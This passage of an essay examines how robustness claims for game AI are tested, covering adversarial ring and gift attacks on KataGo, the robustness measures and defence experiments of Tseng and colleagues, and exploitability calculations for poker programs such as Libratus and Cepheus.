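| Accepted in advance | No, each move is new | Yes | Yes |
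| Located outside the player | Yes | No | No |

The last row matters most. The second and third players resemble Inga because everything they need is in their own memories, and what they did beforehand was ordinary learning. Only the first player might have an extended mind.

We can check this with Clark and Chalmers' observation that an extended system becomes less competent when we remove its outside component, just as it would if we removed part of the brain. Cutting the earpiece connection would leave the first player helpless, but deleting the adversarial program in the middle of the third player's game would change nothing. Clark and Chalmers also distinguish things that are "in the loop" from things at the far end of a long causal chain, which for these players matches the difference between a live tool and a preparation tool.

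It is harder to decide whether the player with the earpiece has an extended mind. The engine works out each move on the spot, so the player has never considered it before and has no more belief about the winning move than Rupert's callers have about a stranger's number. But the Tetris argument does not require earlier acceptance. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a memory module that people could plug into their brains when needed, and they say its processes would be fully cognitive while it was plugged in. On that view, an engine could be part of a player's thinking for the length of a game, though on Rupert's view it would still be a tool.

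It also matters who is in charge. A player who decides when to ask the engine, and what to ask it, is like Otto. The player with the earpiece is more like Digital Andy, and the engine seems to be playing through the person. Nyholm (2023) similarly distinguishes AI that extends people's minds from AI that merely enables them to "behave in artificially intelligent ways". In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher reject the accusation of fallacy but hold that a mind extends into a tool only if the whole system takes responsibility for the meaning of what it does. A player who would repeat a bad move as readily as a good one probably fails that test.

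Many real cases fall in between. A player might ask an engine for several possible moves, reject most of them and change the plan behind another. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for work with generative AI that is partly the person's own intention and partly an extended process. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, treats the integration of tool and user as a matter of degree, with separate scales for dimensions such as trust, reliability and how far the tool has been tailored to its user. If he is right, there may be no exact point at which an engine becomes part of the player.

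The player with the memorised line is easier to classify. Smart and colleagues discuss a language model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which another team built by training an existing model further on his writings. This training changed the model's internal settings, and Smart and colleagues liken it to learning or memorising, whereas Digital Andy looks things up. Vazquez Nunez, who has written about AI and Go players, counts personal notes and flashcards as part of an extended mind but considers Go AI meaningfully different. Even on that view, flashcards left at home play no part in the game.

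Playing a memorised line can still be a fairly small achievement. The player may not understand why the moves work, and if the program deviates on move 20, the player has to continue unaided from there. Shin Jinseo's opening in his second game against KataGo was partly memorised, but he still had to play most of a difficult game after it.

The adversary Pelrine learned from did far worse against Leela Zero than he did. He could not have played those games just by remembering its moves, so the skill he showed in them was largely his own.

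### "No longer you playing"

People argued over Pelrine's wins in February 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety is a common topic. The discussion followed a post called *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which presented the wins as humans beating the best Go programs. One commenter found this misleading because they thought humans had only carried out a strategy that a training program had found with a great deal of computation.

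The post's author replied that this was ordinary computer preparation. Anyone due to play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would study his games with an engine. If the engine found a stunning reply to one of Carlsen's favourite openings, and the challenger won with it, the author asked, would we say the computer had beaten Carlsen? The author asked the same about a line a friend had found, or one from a book Carlsen hadn't read. The author argued that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the score doesn't depend on where they learned them.

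The commenter then proposed a more extreme case, in which the challenger trains a program to play against Carlsen by querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times. The commenter thought it would be "pretty borderline" whether the challenger had beaten him, and that with a strong enough engine it would clearly be "no longer you playing".

The author agreed that taking moves from an engine during the game would be cheating. But if the engine helps only beforehand, the player has to remember what it found. Nobody can memorise an enormous tree of possible games, so the discovery has to be compressed into an idea that works in many positions. When a human coach teaches such ideas, we call them tactics or strategies, and the student still has to learn them and work out when they apply. The author asked what else there was to chess.

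I think the author is right that the engine's strength is a poor guide to how much the player contributed, since a stronger engine may well find an idea that is harder to use. But the argument from memory does not cover every case, as the author admits, because a discovery can also be easy to remember because it is trivial. If the engine discovered that two feeble opening moves would give Carlsen a stroke and make him play at random, a person who played them would not really have beaten him. The author would object just as much if this trick had been easy to find, because the objection is to its simplicity.

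The ring attack is a long way from that. The post explains it in about half a dozen steps but warns readers that they probably could not carry it out. It estimates that Pelrine was a 6-dan amateur when he was active, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. So he deserves credit for winning the games. The team and its training program deserve credit for discovering that KataGo misjudges rings, and the commenter was right to want that mentioned. The two positions are compatible because credit can be shared.

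The extended mind thesis would not help the player with the earpiece either. Clark and Chalmers say that when an outside process is part of someone's thinking, the credit should be spread to include that process. If the engine was part of the player's mind, then a person plus an engine won, and a spectator who wanted to know whether a person alone could beat the program would not have found out.

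### What the test has to settle

A robustness claim does not depend on who deserves credit for the win. A program that loses a ring of stones has the same weakness whether its opponent is Pelrine, the adversary or someone with an earpiece. The easier an exploit is to carry out, the less credit the person deserves and the more people can use it. The company should worry because the friend who fooled its invoice checker with a pencil line needed no skill as a forger.

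The same point follows from the general form of a claim given earlier, that a system succeeds against adversaries in class A who have tools T. Someone persuaded by Clark and Chalmers might list Otto's notebook under A, as part of Otto, while Rupert would list it under T. As long as the notebook is listed under one of them, the claim covers the same attacks, so nobody has to decide whether the adversary's tools are part of the adversary's mind.

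A claim to surpass humans is different because it requires a rule about what counts as a human performance. Pelrine's wins refute the claim that a program beats every unaided person, but a win with an earpiece does not. The player with the memorised line also refutes it, though barely, since the program might win every game in which it avoids that line. A developer could narrow the claim to people who have not studied the program's weaknesses, and KataGo may well satisfy that version. The narrower claim is reasonable as long as the developer states the restriction.

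Suppose Otto wants to enter a memory contest. Whether the organisers should allow his notebook depends on what the contest is for, not on whether the notebook is part of his mind. Organisers who think it is could still ban notebooks because they want to compare what people can do without them. Clark and Chalmers themselves accept that the abilities people carry in their brains and bodies are "of interest in [their] own right". Organisers who agree with Rupert could still allow notebooks if they want to know how well people manage in everyday life.

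The parity principle rules out one bad reason for excluding tools, that they are outside the skull. The principle also applies to the program, because KataGo needs its search to surpass every human. Smart and colleagues make a similar point about language models, arguing that a model may use a calculator when a sum is too hard, since people do. A tester who wants to compare bare minds would have to consider taking away KataGo's search as well as the human's engine. A tester who wants to compare complete systems can let KataGo keep its search, but then needs a good reason other than location for denying the human a computer, such as wanting to know what people can do unaided.

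The same goes for preparation. KataGo's network learned to choose moves by training on the results of its own searches, yet we count its moves as its own even when it plays without search. Pelrine also learned from the results of a computer's search and then played without the computer. Other people built the program he learned from, but a student who learns from a coach or a book also relies on other people's work. Anyone who discounts his strategy because a search found it should also discount what KataGo learned from search, which would leave very little of KataGo's skill.

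## Three measures of robustness, tried on repaired versions of KataGo

After David Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training, the repaired program stopped losing to the adversary that had exposed the problem. But a robustness claim also covers attacks nobody has tried yet. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against Wu's repaired program and against two defended programs of their own.

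The researchers expected robustness to be easy to achieve in Go. The programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and resisting an adversary does not conflict with playing well. A short explanation is enough to teach even a novice to stop the ring attack. But every practical Go program has some weakness, so the researchers proposed three definitions of robustness that a real program might meet.

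### Human-robustness

Roughly, a system is human-robust if its worst performance is better than people's average performance. In the formal definition, a hypothetical observer knows everything about the situation and can hand any of the system's decisions to a person. The system is human-robust in an environment if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, would "consistently and intentionally" get a substantially better result.

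"Ordinary skill" comes from patent law, where it means having normal knowledge of a field but not genius. A tester can change the standard by naming beginners, professionals or the world champion instead.

The observer tells the person when to step in, but not what to do. Otherwise, someone watching KataGo would have to guess which of its moves was the blunder or play better than KataGo all game. People who chose the moment after seeing how the game ended would also know what the blunder led to, which is more help than ordinary skill provides.

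"Consistently" rules out lucky guesses, since even a random choice is sometimes right. "Intentionally" rules out good moves made for bad reasons. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that cannot escape. This usually wastes moves, but it might happen to stop an adversary from using those stones later. The beginners would lose that protection as they improved. In Go, a "substantially better" result can mean a win instead of a loss or, more strictly, a gain of more than about five points.

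The definition has to specify the environment because someone can always invent one in which the system must fail. Tseng and colleagues imagine an overwhelmingly strong opponent that resigns as soon as it detects that it is playing a human. Any person would do better than any program against this opponent, but we would learn nothing about the program from that result. In their tests, E contains the opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computation and grey-box access to the program.

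E therefore covers what the general form of a claim specifies as the adversary's class, tools, access and budget. It can allow the adversary any amount of software, while the person who steps in needs none, so a tester can give the adversary tools and still hold the system to the standard of an unaided human.

KataGo fails even the weakest version of this test. In a typical ring game, the adversary has a small group inside the ring with few liberties and no way to escape. An amateur who took over in time would almost always capture that group and save the ring.

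### The cost of training an adversary

The second measure, training-compute robustness, is the least computation needed to train a successful adversary. Tseng and colleagues define it at a level p, the share of games the program may still win. An adversary succeeds at that level if it wins at least 1 − p of the games while using no more computation per move than the program does.

Without the limit on computation per move, a copy of KataGo that searched ten times longer would count as an attack. The team's adversaries used 600 visits per move. About half of those ran the victim's network and the rest ran a much smaller one, so a move took about as much computation as 300 KataGo visits.

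Dividing the adversary's training cost by the program's gives a ratio that readers can compare across programs. One adversary won 91% of its games against the KataGo of December 2023 after 1,865 GPU-days of training. KataGo itself had used about 33,482, so the ratio is:

*1,865 ÷ 33,482 = 0.056, or about 6%*

KataGo's relative robustness at the 9% level is therefore at most 6%. It could be lower, because someone else might find a cheaper attack.

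The ratio also depends on how accurately the compute used to train the program can be estimated. Wang and colleagues divided the original ring adversary's 2,223 GPU-days by an estimate of at least 15,881 for KataGo and got 14%. Tseng and colleagues divided the same 2,223 by 21,681 and got 10%, although the adversary and the KataGo network it attacked were the same.

Nobody has an exact total for KataGo because volunteers have trained it on their own machines since late 2020. Tseng and colleagues started from the 6,730 GPU-days of the last official run before that. In the later part of that run, a million rows of training data cost about 7.16 GPU-days. The volunteers had since added about 1,669 million rows, using more search per move, which the team estimated made each row 1.25 times as expensive:

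*6,730 + 1,669 × 7.16 × 1.25 ≈ 21,700 GPU-days*

Without the factor of 1.25, the total would be about 18,700 and the ratio 12%, so the extra search explains about half of the difference. The rest arises mainly because Wang and colleagues relied on the early part of the official run, when KataGo used smaller networks. A reader who saw only the two percentages might think the attack now needed less compute.

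### How much extra thinking helps

A robust system should be able to catch its own mistakes if it has more time to check its work. Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. If there are several adversaries, the measure is the slowest of these rates.

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had each program play a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. More search helps against the copy because it improves ordinary play. If more search helps much less against an adversary, the program has a weakness that its search has trouble finding.

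They also built a position on an 11-by-11 board where extra search corrects a program's mistake. Black is winning, but with 512 visits one of their programs estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they changed one stone so that the ring was no longer closed, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program got the original position right, estimating White's chance at 6.5%. In a real game, however, the fatal move can come long before the capture, so the program may have to search much further ahead to detect the danger.

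### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

For the first defence, Wu added hand-made positions to KataGo's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they trained a new program that uses a transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table shows the share of games that adversaries won and how much compute their training took, including any training they inherited from earlier adversaries.

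| Defence | Attack | Adversary's wins | GPU-days, adversary ÷ program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 1,865 ÷ 33,482 | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 ÷ 33,482 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 ÷ 41,511 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final adversary | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 ÷ 28,296 | 26% |
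| Nine rounds | Ring, separate adversary | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 1,401 ÷ 28,296 | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 | 2,632 ÷ 563 | 467% |

The visit counts refer to the defended program. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 version of KataGo was already superhuman with 64 visits, so none of these wins depended on weakening it to human strength.

### Hand-made positions

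At first, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from ring positions he had written by hand. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of ring. Early in the repair, he wrote in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that KataGo had improved mostly in positions close to the capture. He said it would need more rounds of training to recognise the danger earlier in the game, and he thought it was probably still quite exploitable in the meantime.

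He was right. After five months of this training, an adversary that Wang and colleagues had retrained still won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found two attacks against the December 2023 version, which had trained on such positions for a year. One was a new ring attack, and the other was the gift attack, which does not use a ring.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo would normally take one stone back at once, but the adversary has arranged the board so that doing so would recreate an earlier position, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary uses the extra turn to save a large group that should have died. The gift would not help KataGo even without the rule. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions did not change when he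 changed the rule.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May version, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring adversary won 3% at 4,096 visits, down from 65%. Tseng and colleagues then gave the adversary that had won 47% of its games a year earlier another 293 GPU-days of training against the May version. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% at 4,096 visits.

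In the table, this adversary's training compute is 9% of KataGo's because it includes all the training the adversary inherited. A team that already had the earlier adversary needed only 293 ÷ 41,511, or about 0.7%, of KataGo's compute for the new attack. The 9% figure estimates the compute needed to start from nothing, while 0.7% is closer to what a developer should expect an attacker to need after the developer publishes a repair for a known attack.

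Extra search helped surprisingly little against the larger ring. Raising KataGo's search 16-fold, from 4,096 visits to 65,536, lowered the adversary's win rate only from 75% to 56%. Tseng and colleagues' estimates for their transformer program suggest that doubling its visits at this level adds about 110 Elo points. If KataGo gained as much, its four doublings would add about 440 points, enough to cut an ordinary opponent's win rate from 75% to about 19%. This comparison is rough because it borrows a figure from another program, but in the team's direct tests against fixed copies, the strongest adversaries also held up unusually well against extra search.

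The gift attack weakened much faster, and its win rate dropped sharply beyond 1,024 visits. Kellin Pelrine also found it hard to use. He beat the December 2023 version with it when KataGo had one visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. The attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to select a move there, but not enough to find the consequences a few moves later. The adversary program apparently manages that balance better than a person can. So at normal levels of search, the gift attack may require a tool during the game, whereas the ring attack requires one only for preparation.

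The amount of compute used to train an adversary is a poor guide to how easily a person can copy its attack. *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games from the project, describes Pelrine's attempts to use two ring attacks against the December 2023 version. With the first, he needed more than 20 tries to beat KataGo at 512 visits, and he succeeded only when the move that doomed the ring also threatened something else. The second attack used a larger ring, and he won on his third try, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits.

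### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could write positions to counter an attack only after someone had found it. Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They started with the unrepaired KataGo of 2022 and the original ring adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo on games, 82% against itself and 18% against a frozen copy of the current adversary. When KataGo stopped improving against that adversary, they trained the adversary against the new KataGo.

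KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each frozen adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. After nine rounds it could beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But the team then trained a new, ninth adversary against the finished program, and it won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

All nine adversaries used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. A person who could stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

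The defence also made KataGo slightly worse at ordinary Go. The unrepaired version won 66% of its games against the repaired one when both used 4,096 visits. The repaired version was still clearly superhuman.

The 26% in the table understates the attacker's compute relative to the program's, because the program's 28,296 GPU-days include those used on the first eight adversaries. KataGo's own training took about 22,000 GPU-days, and counting only that raises the ratio to 33%. The final adversary also built on the training from every earlier round, and its last round alone took 1,005 GPU-days.

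An outside attacker would not have had the intermediate versions, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries without them. One got KataGo to build a long ring held together by shapes that are usually safe, then threatened to cut one of them. KataGo defended against the cut and lost the whole ring. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other began by passing for several moves and won 91% at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096. Training it took 2,434 GPU-days, or 9% of the program's total.

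The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. An early version of the original ring adversary won 64.6% of games at 4,096 visits against the KataGo whose early passing Wang's team had fixed, after about 750 GPU-days of training. The only adversary known to do about as well against the nine-round version took 7,337 GPU-days, nearly ten times as much. One that needs less training may exist, but training the two outside adversaries had not produced it when their progress stalled.

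Across the nine rounds, finding attacks by training adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 spent training KataGo to resist them. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers call defence against any fixed attack "quick and easy". They hope that a faster way of finding attacks would let a developer train against enough of them to remove the vulnerability. Nine rounds did not come close to exhausting the variations of the ring attack.

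### A transformer

Wu attributed the ring problem to KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information about liberties from stone to stone. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board within one layer, so switching to one might remove the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a 16-layer transformer by having it play itself, using a method similar to KataGo's. They estimate that it played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and slightly above it with 65,536. It also won two of three games against professionals, which *Vision transformer*, another page of the project's games, analyses move by move. The loss began with the flying dagger, also called the flying knife, a sequence that Shin Jinseo later played against KataGo. Wu had trained KataGo on hand-made positions from that sequence, but the transformer had not been trained on them.

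The ring attack still worked against the transformer. The original adversary, though amateurs can beat it, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits without further training. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting and found this the easiest of the attacks to carry out.

This is strong evidence that convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play training, since a program that plays only copies of itself rarely has to defend a ring. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. But their own transformer also misjudged rings on small boards, where depth should matter less, and its weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of fading.

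The compute ratio is misleading here. The adversary's total was 467% of the transformer's, mainly because the transformer took little compute to train and the adversary's total included 2,223 GPU-days from the earlier attack on KataGo. The additional training took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's 563. Even the 73% figure would not show that the attack took little compute. Better evidence of a weakness is that the original adversary won any games at all, and that an ordinary player could have prevented the losses.

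### Would any system lose to a strong enough tool?

A sceptic could object that these results are unsurprising. Every fixed Go program has a best response that beats it, so an attacker with enough computing power will eventually find a winning strategy. And if every system fails a test against people with tools, the test can't be used to tell good systems from bad ones.

The objection is correct about a test that gives the attacker unlimited compute, but not about one that measures how much compute the attacker needs, because training a stronger ordinary player takes a lot of it. Two opponents won most of their games against the nine-round program at 4,096 visits. The unrepaired KataGo, which simply plays slightly better Go, won 66% of the time, and its training had taken 77% as much compute as the nine-round program's. The final ring adversary won 59% of the time with 26% as much. The difference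 in compute suggests that the adversary found a shortcut that good play alone would not have provided.

Training an adversary with little compute is not quite enough to prove this, because better training methods can also produce strong players with little compute. KataGo itself overtook ELF OpenGo with far less compute than ELF OpenGo had used. The original ring adversary's losses to amateurs therefore matter too, because they show that it was not a strong player in general.

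Human-robustness answers the objection in another way. If a program lost to a much stronger one through a long series of tiny inaccuracies, the loss would not count against it, because an ordinary player taking over at any point would probably make matters worse. KataGo's ring losses do count, because an amateur could have prevented them.

The test is therefore useful if the result includes how much compute the attack took. Every version of KataGo in the table loses to people with tools, so it is more informative to report that the gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, using about 6% as much compute as KataGo's training.

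### What the cost measure leaves out

The compute figures in the table are all upper bounds on robustness. Finding an adversary shows that the minimum compute needed is no higher than the compute used to train it, but failing to find one proves very little, since nobody can try every training method. Progress in training is also hard to predict. The original ring adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high visits. A tester who had stopped just before that would have greatly overestimated KataGo's robustness.

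Relative robustness at the 50% level also has a trivial upper bound of 100%, because an attacker can repeat the program's own training and use the result, which should win half its games against the original. An attacker with a full copy of the program needs no training, because the copy already wins half the time.

That is why Tseng and colleagues assume grey-box access, although anyone can download KataGo's weights. The restriction keeps the measure meaningful, but a real attacker could do more than it allows. It is unclear how much the weights would help someone who wanted to win more than half the time. In one experiment, the team started an adversary from KataGo's own weights. That adversary made no progress in 50 million training steps, by which point others had clearly improved.

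GPU-days also leave out human knowledge. In the forum thread, Wu recalled testing other Go programs when the ring misjudgement first came to light, in about 2020 or 2021, and finding the same mistake in them. Knowing about the mistake evidently didn't give people a reliable way to exploit it until the adversary supplied one. GPU-days count only the computing used to find that method, which Pelrine could then reuse without training a network.

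### KataGo's networks since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a new attack on the KataGo networks of 2025 and 2026, which differ considerably from those that Tseng and colleagues tested. According to KataGo's training page, the first official release to support transformers came out in July 2026, and the main training run received its first transformer networks in August. The strongest rated network is now a transformer.

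The new design alone is unlikely to have solved the problem, given what happened to the team's own transformer. A mixed design may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, 2025) describes ResTNet, which combines convolutional and transformer designs. Tseng and colleagues report that such a hybrid handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

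Unlike their transformer, KataGo has also trained for years on hand-made ring positions. Wu said in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can vary in size, liberties, eyes, and how they interact with several other groups at once, so there are far too many combinations to cover by hand. He expects some will still fool the network.

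A developer could therefore reasonably claim that today's KataGo resists the known ring attacks much better than the 2022 version did. To claim that it also resists new attacks, the developer would need to test the current network with an adaptive attack. The last such attack, on the May 2024 version, took 293 GPU-days of additional training. Current networks may take more compute to attack, but until someone tries, their training-compute robustness has no published upper bound below the compute needed to train KataGo again.

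## Poker programs and the opponent built to beat them

If one attack on a Go program fails, another might still succeed. For one version of poker, researchers have avoided this problem by calculating the most that any opponent could win against a program, including opponents that nobody has built.

The game is heads-up Texas hold'em, in which two players compete for each other's chips. Before each hand, one player puts a small blind into the pot and the other puts in a big blind twice as large. Each player gets two private cards, and then there are four rounds of betting. Three shared cards are dealt face up after the first round, one after the second, and one after the third. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise it. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. The players swap positions after every hand. Limit hold'em has fixed bet sizes,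 while no-limit players can bet anything up to all their chips.

Researchers measure poker results in milli-big-blinds (mbb), or thousandths of a big blind, per hand. A player who folds every hand alternately loses 1,000 mbb and 500 mbb, averaging 750 per hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) gives 50 mbb per hand as a professional's target.

A player who bet only with strong cards would reveal their hand by betting, so good players also bluff, and they vary when they do it. A poker strategy therefore assigns a probability to each possible action in every situation. A strategy with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time.

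### Winning matches and being hard to exploit

For years, researchers ranked poker programs by having them play each other. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) showed how to calculate a limit hold'em program's exact exploitability, which is how much it would lose on average to the best possible opponent against it. The two measures ranked programs differently. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in a 2010 competition, was exploitable for 300 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A version of another program, Hyperborean, lost to Rockhopper by only 3 mbb per hand and was exploitable for 135. PULPO won the event that rewarded taking the most from the whole field, but was exploitable for 399.

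PULPO's success makes sense because an equilibrium strategy protects a player but doesn't take full advantage of opponents' mistakes. A program can often win more from weak opponents by playing in a way that a well-prepared opponent could exploit.

The same paper examined Polaris, which beat professionals at limit hold'em in 2008. Each of its five component strategies was exploitable for 227 to 264 mbb per hand, at least four times the win rate a professional aims for. The professionals had not found a way to exploit these weaknesses. Johanson and colleagues think an opponent would be unlikely to win the full amount from such a program without knowing its complete strategy beforehand.

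### Libratus

No-limit hold'em took longer. In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four heads-up specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, who shared a $200,000 prize pool. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built it, reported that it won by 147 mbb per hand and finished ahead of each player. That is almost three times the win rate a professional aims for, and about a fifth of what the humans would have lost by folding every hand.

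Earlier programs worked out a strategy for a simplified game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bet $101, the program might treat it as $100. Libratus also started from such a strategy, but in the later betting rounds it calculated a new one for the actual cards and bets. During the match, it recorded which first-round bet sizes its opponents used most and how far these were from the sizes it had prepared for. It calculated responses overnight and added the finished ones to its strategy by morning.

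Libratus therefore changed as the professionals probed it, while KataGo stayed the same as Pelrine repeatedly attacked its rings of stones. Someone with a frozen copy of Libratus could search it for weaknesses without the program changing in the meantime.

The match is good evidence that Libratus was better than the best human specialists, but it did not measure how much a best response would win against the program. Brown and Sandholm calculated exploitability only in smaller games with two or three betting rounds. In those games, calculating a response to an unexpected bet instead of rounding the bet size cut exploitability by more than a factor of ten.

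Their tests also show how a developer can improve a program's results against other programs while making it easier to exploit. Without its later-round calculations, Libratus lost to the previous leading program, Baby Tartanian8, by 8 mbb per hand. After the team removed actions it rarely chose, it won by 18. The margins of error overlap, so the gain is uncertain, but the team notes that this kind of change makes a program more predictable and therefore more exploitable.

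### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an opponent to find out how much existing no-limit programs could lose. Their method, local best response, needs access to the program's strategy but is never given its cards. At each decision, it calculates how likely the program is to hold each possible pair of cards.

Suppose the program always raises with two aces but raises with a seven and a two only one time in ten. After a raise, the odds that it holds the aces rather than the seven and two are ten times what they were before. Local best response makes this adjustment after every action, for every hand the program could have.

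It then chooses its own action by assuming that nobody will bet again after the program's immediate reply. When there is no bet to match, the value of betting an amount *a* is:

*value = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a]*

Here *f* is the probability that the program folds, and *w* is the probability of winning if it calls. Take an invented example with 10 big blinds in the pot and a hand that would win 30% of the time if both players checked to the end. Checking is worth 0.3 × 10, or 3 big blinds. Suppose the program would fold 70% of its possible hands to a bet of 10, and the remaining hands would lose only 10% of the time:

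*0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) = 4.9*

The bluff is worth more than checking, so the local best response algorithm bets. It compares several bet sizes the same way and folds if every other action has a negative value.

Lisý and Bowling tested it on four programs from the annual computer poker competition. Here is the most it won from each, next to the cost of folding every hand:

| Strategy | Loss, mbb per hand |
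|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

The results showed with 97.5% confidence that each program was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb per hand. Each program would have lost less than a quarter as much to its worst opponent by folding every hand. Yet Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where the margin in each match between the top three was less than 24 mbb per hand.

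Much of the weakness came from the programs treating different hands as the same. Local best response won at least 407 mbb per hand from every program even when it could only fold or call, so it did not need unusual bets to beat them.

The tests did not include Libratus, which played its match the following month, or Baby Tartanian8, the competition's winner. The programs tested were not clearly superhuman. Moravčík and colleagues describe programs of this type as weaker than expert humans, and one of them, Claudico, had lost to professionals by 91 mbb per hand in 2015. Polaris is therefore the better example of a program that beat professionals despite a large, measured weakness.

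Lisý and Bowling also did not test whether a person could learn to win this way. Pelrine could remember how to surround a ring, but local best response, as they used it, ran during play and recalculated the odds for up to 1,326 hands at every decision.

### Cepheus and every possible opponent

In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that no opponent could win more than 0.986 mbb per hand, on average, from their program Cepheus. The best limit program that Johanson and colleagues had measured four years earlier was more than 100 times as exploitable.

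Cepheus's strategy came from a program playing against itself. For every decision, the program kept a running total of how much better each action would have done than its current strategy, then chose the actions with positive totals more often. Repeating this brought the strategy closer to an equilibrium. The calculation took 68.5 days on a cluster of computers and would have taken about 900 years on a single processor core. The team then calculated the best response to the finished strategy and how much that response would win.

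That number covers opponents with any tools. A professional, a team with a supercomputer and an adversary trained on a copy of Cepheus would each end up with a strategy, which is a rule for what to do with their cards after each sequence of bets. The calculation finds the strategy that wins the most against Cepheus. In the general form of a claim given earlier, A includes every possible player, T includes every tool, and B is unlimited. Q can include Cepheus's complete strategy, since the best response is calculated from it.

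Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially weakly solved" because a human lifetime of play would not be enough to distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player with high confidence. They imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always using the best response. One hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so they set the threshold at:

*1.64 × 5 ÷ √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds*

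This is about 1.05 mbb per hand, just above Cepheus's exploitability. The figure 1.64 comes from the 95% confidence level they chose.

The threshold is probabilistic. Over those 61 million hands, the perfect opponent would win about 60,500 big blinds on average, with a standard deviation of about 39,200. They would have roughly a 94% chance of finishing ahead, but slightly less than a 50% chance of winning by enough to rule out luck at the 95% level.

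The bound still depends on several assumptions:

- **The rules stay the same.** The calculation covers two players, fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. It does not cover no-limit hold'em or a table where two opponents secretly cooperate against Cepheus.
- **The players take turns as dealer.** The dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand under perfect play, so an opponent who always dealt could win far more than 0.986.
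- **The cards and the program's random choices stay secret.** Knowing how often Cepheus bluffs is allowed, but seeing its cards or predicting its next random choice is not.
- **The program plays the strategy that the team analysed.** An opponent who broke into the machine and changed it would be playing against something else.

These assumptions limit the contest but not how cleverly an opponent can play within it. A test against people with tools could still find a bug or a leak of the cards, but under these assumptions it could not find a strategy that wins more than the bound.

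The result also supports the claim that no person, with or without a computer, can expect to beat Cepheus by more than 0.986 mbb per hand. But another program might win more from a particular group of weak players, as PULPO did in its competition.

### Why this does not work for Go

Calculating a best response normally means going through every possible state of the game. Limit hold'em has about 9.17 × 10^17 states, which would take about ten years even at three billion a second. Johanson and colleagues reduced the work by following the public betting and shared cards, and evaluating all possible private hands together at each point. They also combined situations that were identical except for swapped suits, and split the remaining work into 24,570 parts that computers could do separately. The calculation took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

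Go is far too large for this calculation, and no known shortcut comes close to making it feasible. No-limit hold'em, with more than 10^160 decision points, is also too large, so the main difference is size, not hidden cards. Exact calculations remain useful in much smaller games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains a poker program to take advantage of weak play, describes exploitability as exactly computable for Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, and Leduc poker, which uses six.

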